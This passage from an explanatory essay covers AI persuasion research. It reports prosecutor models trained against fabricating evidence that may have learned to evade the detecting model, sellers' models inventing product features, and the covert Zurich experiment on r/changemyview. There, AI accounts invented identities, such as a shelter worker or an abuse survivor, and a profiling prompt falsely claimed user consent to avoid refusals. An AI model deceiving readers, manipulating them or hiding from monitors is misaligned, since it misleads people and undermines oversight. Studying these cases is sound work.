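Suppose an honest case raises the probability from 10% to 60%, and adding false evidence raises it to 90%. The old reward is 0.5 for the honest case and 0.8 for the case with false evidence. The new reward is 0.5 for both, so a single forbidden strategy increases the reward only if it adds more than 30 percentage points.

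After 200 steps, the models used 55% to 57% fewer forbidden strategies than before training. Their effect on the judge grew by about 27%, while the effect of models rewarded only for convictions, with no penalty, grew by 76% in one case and more than doubled in the other. Starting with a model fine-tuned on honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini led to larger reductions in forbidden strategies and somewhat more persuasion.

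The penalty reduced threats and other coercive strategies more than it reduced falsehoods. One possible reason is that it applied only once per trial to each type of strategy, so a prosecutor that had already invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without a further penalty. The measured improvement is also less certain than it looks. The model that imposed the penalty also counted the forbidden strategies afterwards, so training may have partly taught the prosecutor to avoid detection. The judge was another copy of the same model, and no people took part in the trials.

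A reward for accuracy is easier to design when there is an answer key. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a scheme for question answering in which a made-up answer scores −1 and an admission of ignorance scores 0, which gives the model an incentive to say that it doesn't know. A model rewarded only for changing minds usually has no such incentive, because admitting ignorance rarely persuades anyone.

Yang and colleagues tried to make honesty profitable without an answer key or retraining. In their simulated marketplace, customers who felt misled could complain, which lowered the seller's star rating and, in turn, its sales. Complaints counted only above roughly the level that honest sellers receive by mistake. Those complaints counted more against highly rated sellers, because buyers check those sellers' claims less carefully. When a seller's rating fell, its model received a short reminder to reconsider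 what might have caused the loss.

The models invented far fewer features under this system, but kept inventing them when their ratings could not fall. Stating the rule in the prompt did not lead to the same self-correction, which required both lost sales and the reminder.

This approach depends on customers finding out that they were misled. Someone who buys a jacket sold as waterproof will find out whether it is the first time it rains, but a person whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory may never get a similar test, and may trust the chatbot more than before.

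## The Reddit experiment and the rules against manipulation

On 26 April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, told its members that some of the accounts they had been arguing with for months were posting comments written by language models. Researchers from the University of Zurich had set up the accounts to test how well AI changes minds outside the laboratory. Unlike the participants in the political experiments, these users had not agreed to take part in research, and the researchers did not tell them in the comments that they were part of a study.

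### A forum that scores changed minds

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster judges the replies and awards a *delta* to any that changes their mind, even partly. In one discussion, the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. Someone asked why schools shouldn't pay all teachers more, and the poster agreed and awarded a delta.

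*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous and unpublished draft by the researchers, describes how the system worked.

1. It skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the others at random to one of three conditions.
2. It wrote 16 replies to each post.
3. Another language model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

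This is best-of-N selection, with an AI judge standing in for the forum's users. The draft mentions no step that scored accuracy.

In the *generic* condition, the models received only the post. In the *personalisation* condition, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the *community aligned* condition, the researchers used GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas.

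| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalisation | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, the personalised comments did better than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. But the personal details may have added nothing, since the 1.2-point lead over the generic comments amounts to about two extra deltas if the groups were about equal in size. Imitating past winners seems to have made the system worse, although that condition also used a single model, while the other two used several.

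The researchers never published a full paper, so these rates have not been peer reviewed. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478, because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. People who delete a post may be less likely to have enjoyed the replies. Still, if none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would be about 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The rates also do not separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of invented life stories, which is a harder problem.

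### Invented witnesses

One account wrote, "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" how setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints this comment and others in which accounts claimed to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter or a male survivor of statutory rape. *META*, the CMV Mod Team's (2025) announcement to the forum, also lists a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital among the claimed identities.

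These lapses were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The writer claimed a social, professional or experiential identity in 42.9% of them and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Every such claim was false, since a language model has no such identity or experience. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials, so the accounts posed far more often as people with personal experience than as experts.

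Jaidka and Ahmed used a Llama model to label the comments and checked samples of its work. Some of their conclusions go further than their counts support. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but in their table it appears in 24% of comments, well behind the availability heuristic (44%), in which a vivid case stands in for evidence of how common something is. Their comparison with human commenters relies on earlier studies of the forum, not on human replies to the same posts. The released comments also carry no record of the model or condition that produced them. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so their counts don't show whether the invented identities won more deltas.

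### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, expecting to explain the study to the forum. The moderators instead complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication. The ethics commission replied that it had issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. It also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate given the insights they offered.

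After the announcement, Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

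The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university says the committee called the Reddit part "exceptionally challenging" when it reviewed the project in April 2024. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also says the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers.

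The draft reports that no user of the forum ever said they suspected AI had written the comments, and it presents this as a sign that such accounts could blend into online communities. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

### Consent, identity and personal data

The researchers experimented on people without their consent, lied to them about who was speaking, and used their personal data in ways they hadn't agreed to. Each of these wrongs could occur without the others. The generic condition involved no profiling but still lacked consent. A study with willing volunteers could still deceive them with a chatbot posing as a rape survivor. An openly labelled chatbot could still infer your politics from your old posts and tailor its arguments to them.

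Even if every argument in the comments had been accurate, the researchers would still have experimented on members without their knowledge or consent, in a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI. The moderators say they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

The false identities would have misled readers even if the comments had otherwise been accurate. Readers reasonably give extra weight to a shelter worker's account of what she has seen, because she was there. The same account from a language model is not evidence, even if it happens to match what real shelter workers report. A reader could check the general argument and find it sound, yet still be wrong about how much support it had. Removing the invented biographies would have helped, but readers would still have assumed that a person had written the comment, as the forum's rules entitled them to.

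The experiment also harmed people outside the conversations. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists the marginalised groups the accounts impersonated, the forum itself, and other researchers who depend on public trust. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether members would now trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust.

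An accurate personal profile is arguably more intrusive than an inaccurate one. Members had posted their comments publicly, but they had not agreed to have their ethnicity and politics guessed from them. 404 Media published the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and added that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. This was probably meant to keep the model from refusing.

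### What can be said for the researchers

The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people were unaware of it, because the targets of a covert influence campaign wouldn't know about it either. This is a serious point, given the doubts about whether laboratory results carry over to ordinary life. They also chose a forum where people ask to have their views challenged, and told the moderators what they had done.

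The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports the researchers' defence that a team member checked each comment and that none advocated a harmful position. But a reviewer looking for harmful positions will approve a moving, moderate comment from an invented survivor, and the review did let through false claims about who was writing.

Some deception can be compatible with consent. Swissinfo cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who accept that some misinformation studies must hide their exact purpose, as long as participants know they are in a study. The AI Security Institute's 2026 experiments similarly used volunteers but didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. This design is less realistic, but it would have avoided the most serious objection to the Zurich study, which was the lack of consent.

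The moderators overstate their case when they say the research shows nothing new. Nobody can learn from an archive how a real author would have answered a new reply. But the Zurich study may not have answered that question, since the researchers couldn't confirm that the authors were human or that rival commenters weren't using AI.

### What the EU's ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, so only the last weeks of the experiment could fall under it. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that a practice falls under this ban only if it meets all of the conditions.

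| Condition | Would the experiment meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, at least where it invented an identity |
| The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially | Arguable, because the aim was to change opinions |
| It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Probably, where the reader relied on false testimony |
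| People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Probably for some, if awarding a delta counts |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful for most comments |

The technique is the easiest condition to establish. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, which matters for models that learn manipulative tactics from a reward. Intent is hardly in question for the Reddit accounts, because the researchers meant to persuade and knew readers would take the accounts for people.

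Distortion of behaviour is harder to show. Someone who changes their mind about teachers' pay may never act on it, and the only recorded act is awarding a delta. The draft's figures also don't show what a particular poster would have done without the AI comment, because they compare AI comments with typical human ones. That poster might have changed their mind anyway after reading the other replies.

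The case probably fails on harm, because losing an argument about pay or pit bulls is not a significant harm. Some users were distressed when they learned the truth. The information scientist Casey Fiesler said their reaction showed that the study had done harm, but the university called the risks minimal. A court could also consider harm to the forum as a group. If the same accounts had used the same invented doctors and patients to talk people out of taking insulin, the harm would be clear, though the deception and loss of autonomy would be the same in kind. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what people were persuaded to do.

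### The exemption for research

Even a harmful version of the experiment might have fallen outside the Act, which exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give research on how people respond to deceptive stimuli as an example of what remains permitted. Being based in Switzerland would not by itself have exempted the researchers, because the guidelines explain that the Act covers a user outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it.

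The Act separately exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Those tests fall under special rules that require participants' informed consent. The Zurich system was built only for research, which suggests that the broader exemption applies, but it ran on commercial models that were not built only for research. It is unclear how a court would treat that combination.

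Exempt research must still meet recognised ethical standards and comply with other laws, especially data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to information that reveals ethnic origin or political opinions, and the experiment used a profiling model to guess both. Swissinfo reports that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not yet decided whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Of the experiment's wrongs, the use of personal data may therefore have had the clearest legal remedy, although it seems to have contributed least to the accounts' success.

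For ordinary products, the European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and expects deployers not to bypass them. Falsely telling a model that people have consented looks like an attempt to bypass such safeguards.

### Disclosure duties

Article 50 of the Act covers transparency rather than harm. If an AI system talks directly to people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, more than a year after the experiment ended.

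The duty to label published text does not apply when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Zurich team reviewed its comments but posted them under false names, so it can hardly claim to have taken responsibility for them towards readers.

An AI label would have removed the false impression that a person was writing, and probably most of the invented biographies with it. People who posted would still not have known that a model had guessed their age and politics, or that the comment they received had beaten 15 others in a contest. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough on their own and propose independent audits of how AI systems build credibility.

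### Developers' thresholds for dangerous persuasion

OpenAI had already used r/changemyview to measure persuasion, without posting anything there. Its models wrote replies to existing posts, and human testers rated them against replies written by people. In its January 2025 report on the model o3-mini, OpenAI placed its recent models between roughly the 80th and 90th percentile of human writers. The moderators called this the more ethical design because it used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and did not experiment on anyone without consent.

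The test avoided the wrongs of the Zurich study, but it measured something slightly different. The testers rated how persuasive a reply seemed, while a delta shows that the person who held the view changed it. Neither measure shows whether the reply was accurate.

Until 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for extra safeguards. The April 2025 version, published less than two weeks before the Reddit announcement, dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The change fits the framework's focus on sudden and severe harm, since opinions usually shift gradually. As a result, a model no longer triggers the framework's safeguards just by being highly persuasive.

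Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it, so it has agreed to assess this risk in Europe after it had stopped tracking it under its own framework.

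More than 1,500 comments on a debating forum would fall far below DeepMind's threshold. That is reasonable for a rule meant for large-scale danger, but it leaves smaller deceptions to the rules on how models should behave in each conversation.

### Guidelines on users' autonomy

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Its 2025 versions barred them from steering users towards an agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. They allowed persuasive political writing in general but not content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Emotional appeals are acceptable if they are accurate and relevant. The constitution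 treats it as a warning sign if a model would be uncomfortable being open about how it is influencing someone.

The Reddit accounts would fail that test, since the researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". The models they used predate these versions of the guidelines, but newer models might not have prevented the experiment either. The models' users were the researchers, not the forum's members. Asking for a persuasive reply to a post looks like an ordinary request for help with writing, and a model can't detect that the reply will appear under a false name or verify a claim that everyone has consented.

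### What a delta leaves out

Laws and guidelines on manipulation refer to informed decisions, concealed aims, consent and harm because these determine whether persuasion is wrongful. A delta doesn't depend on any of them, since an author won over by an imaginary shelter worker would award one as sincerely as the author who was won over by a sensible point about teachers' pay.

More careful judging would not close this gap, because the missing facts are in neither the conversation nor the deltas used to train the system. Someone has to compare what the reader believed about the speaker with the truth to know whether a decision was informed, and follow what the reader did next to know whether it caused harm.

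Researchers could measure part of what is missing by telling the post's author, after a debate, who wrote the reply, how it was selected and which personal details it used, then asking whether they would still award the delta. An author persuaded by the argument would have little reason to withdraw it, but one who had trusted the shelter worker might. The draft reports no such follow-up, although the researchers had planned from the start to reveal the experiment to the forum.
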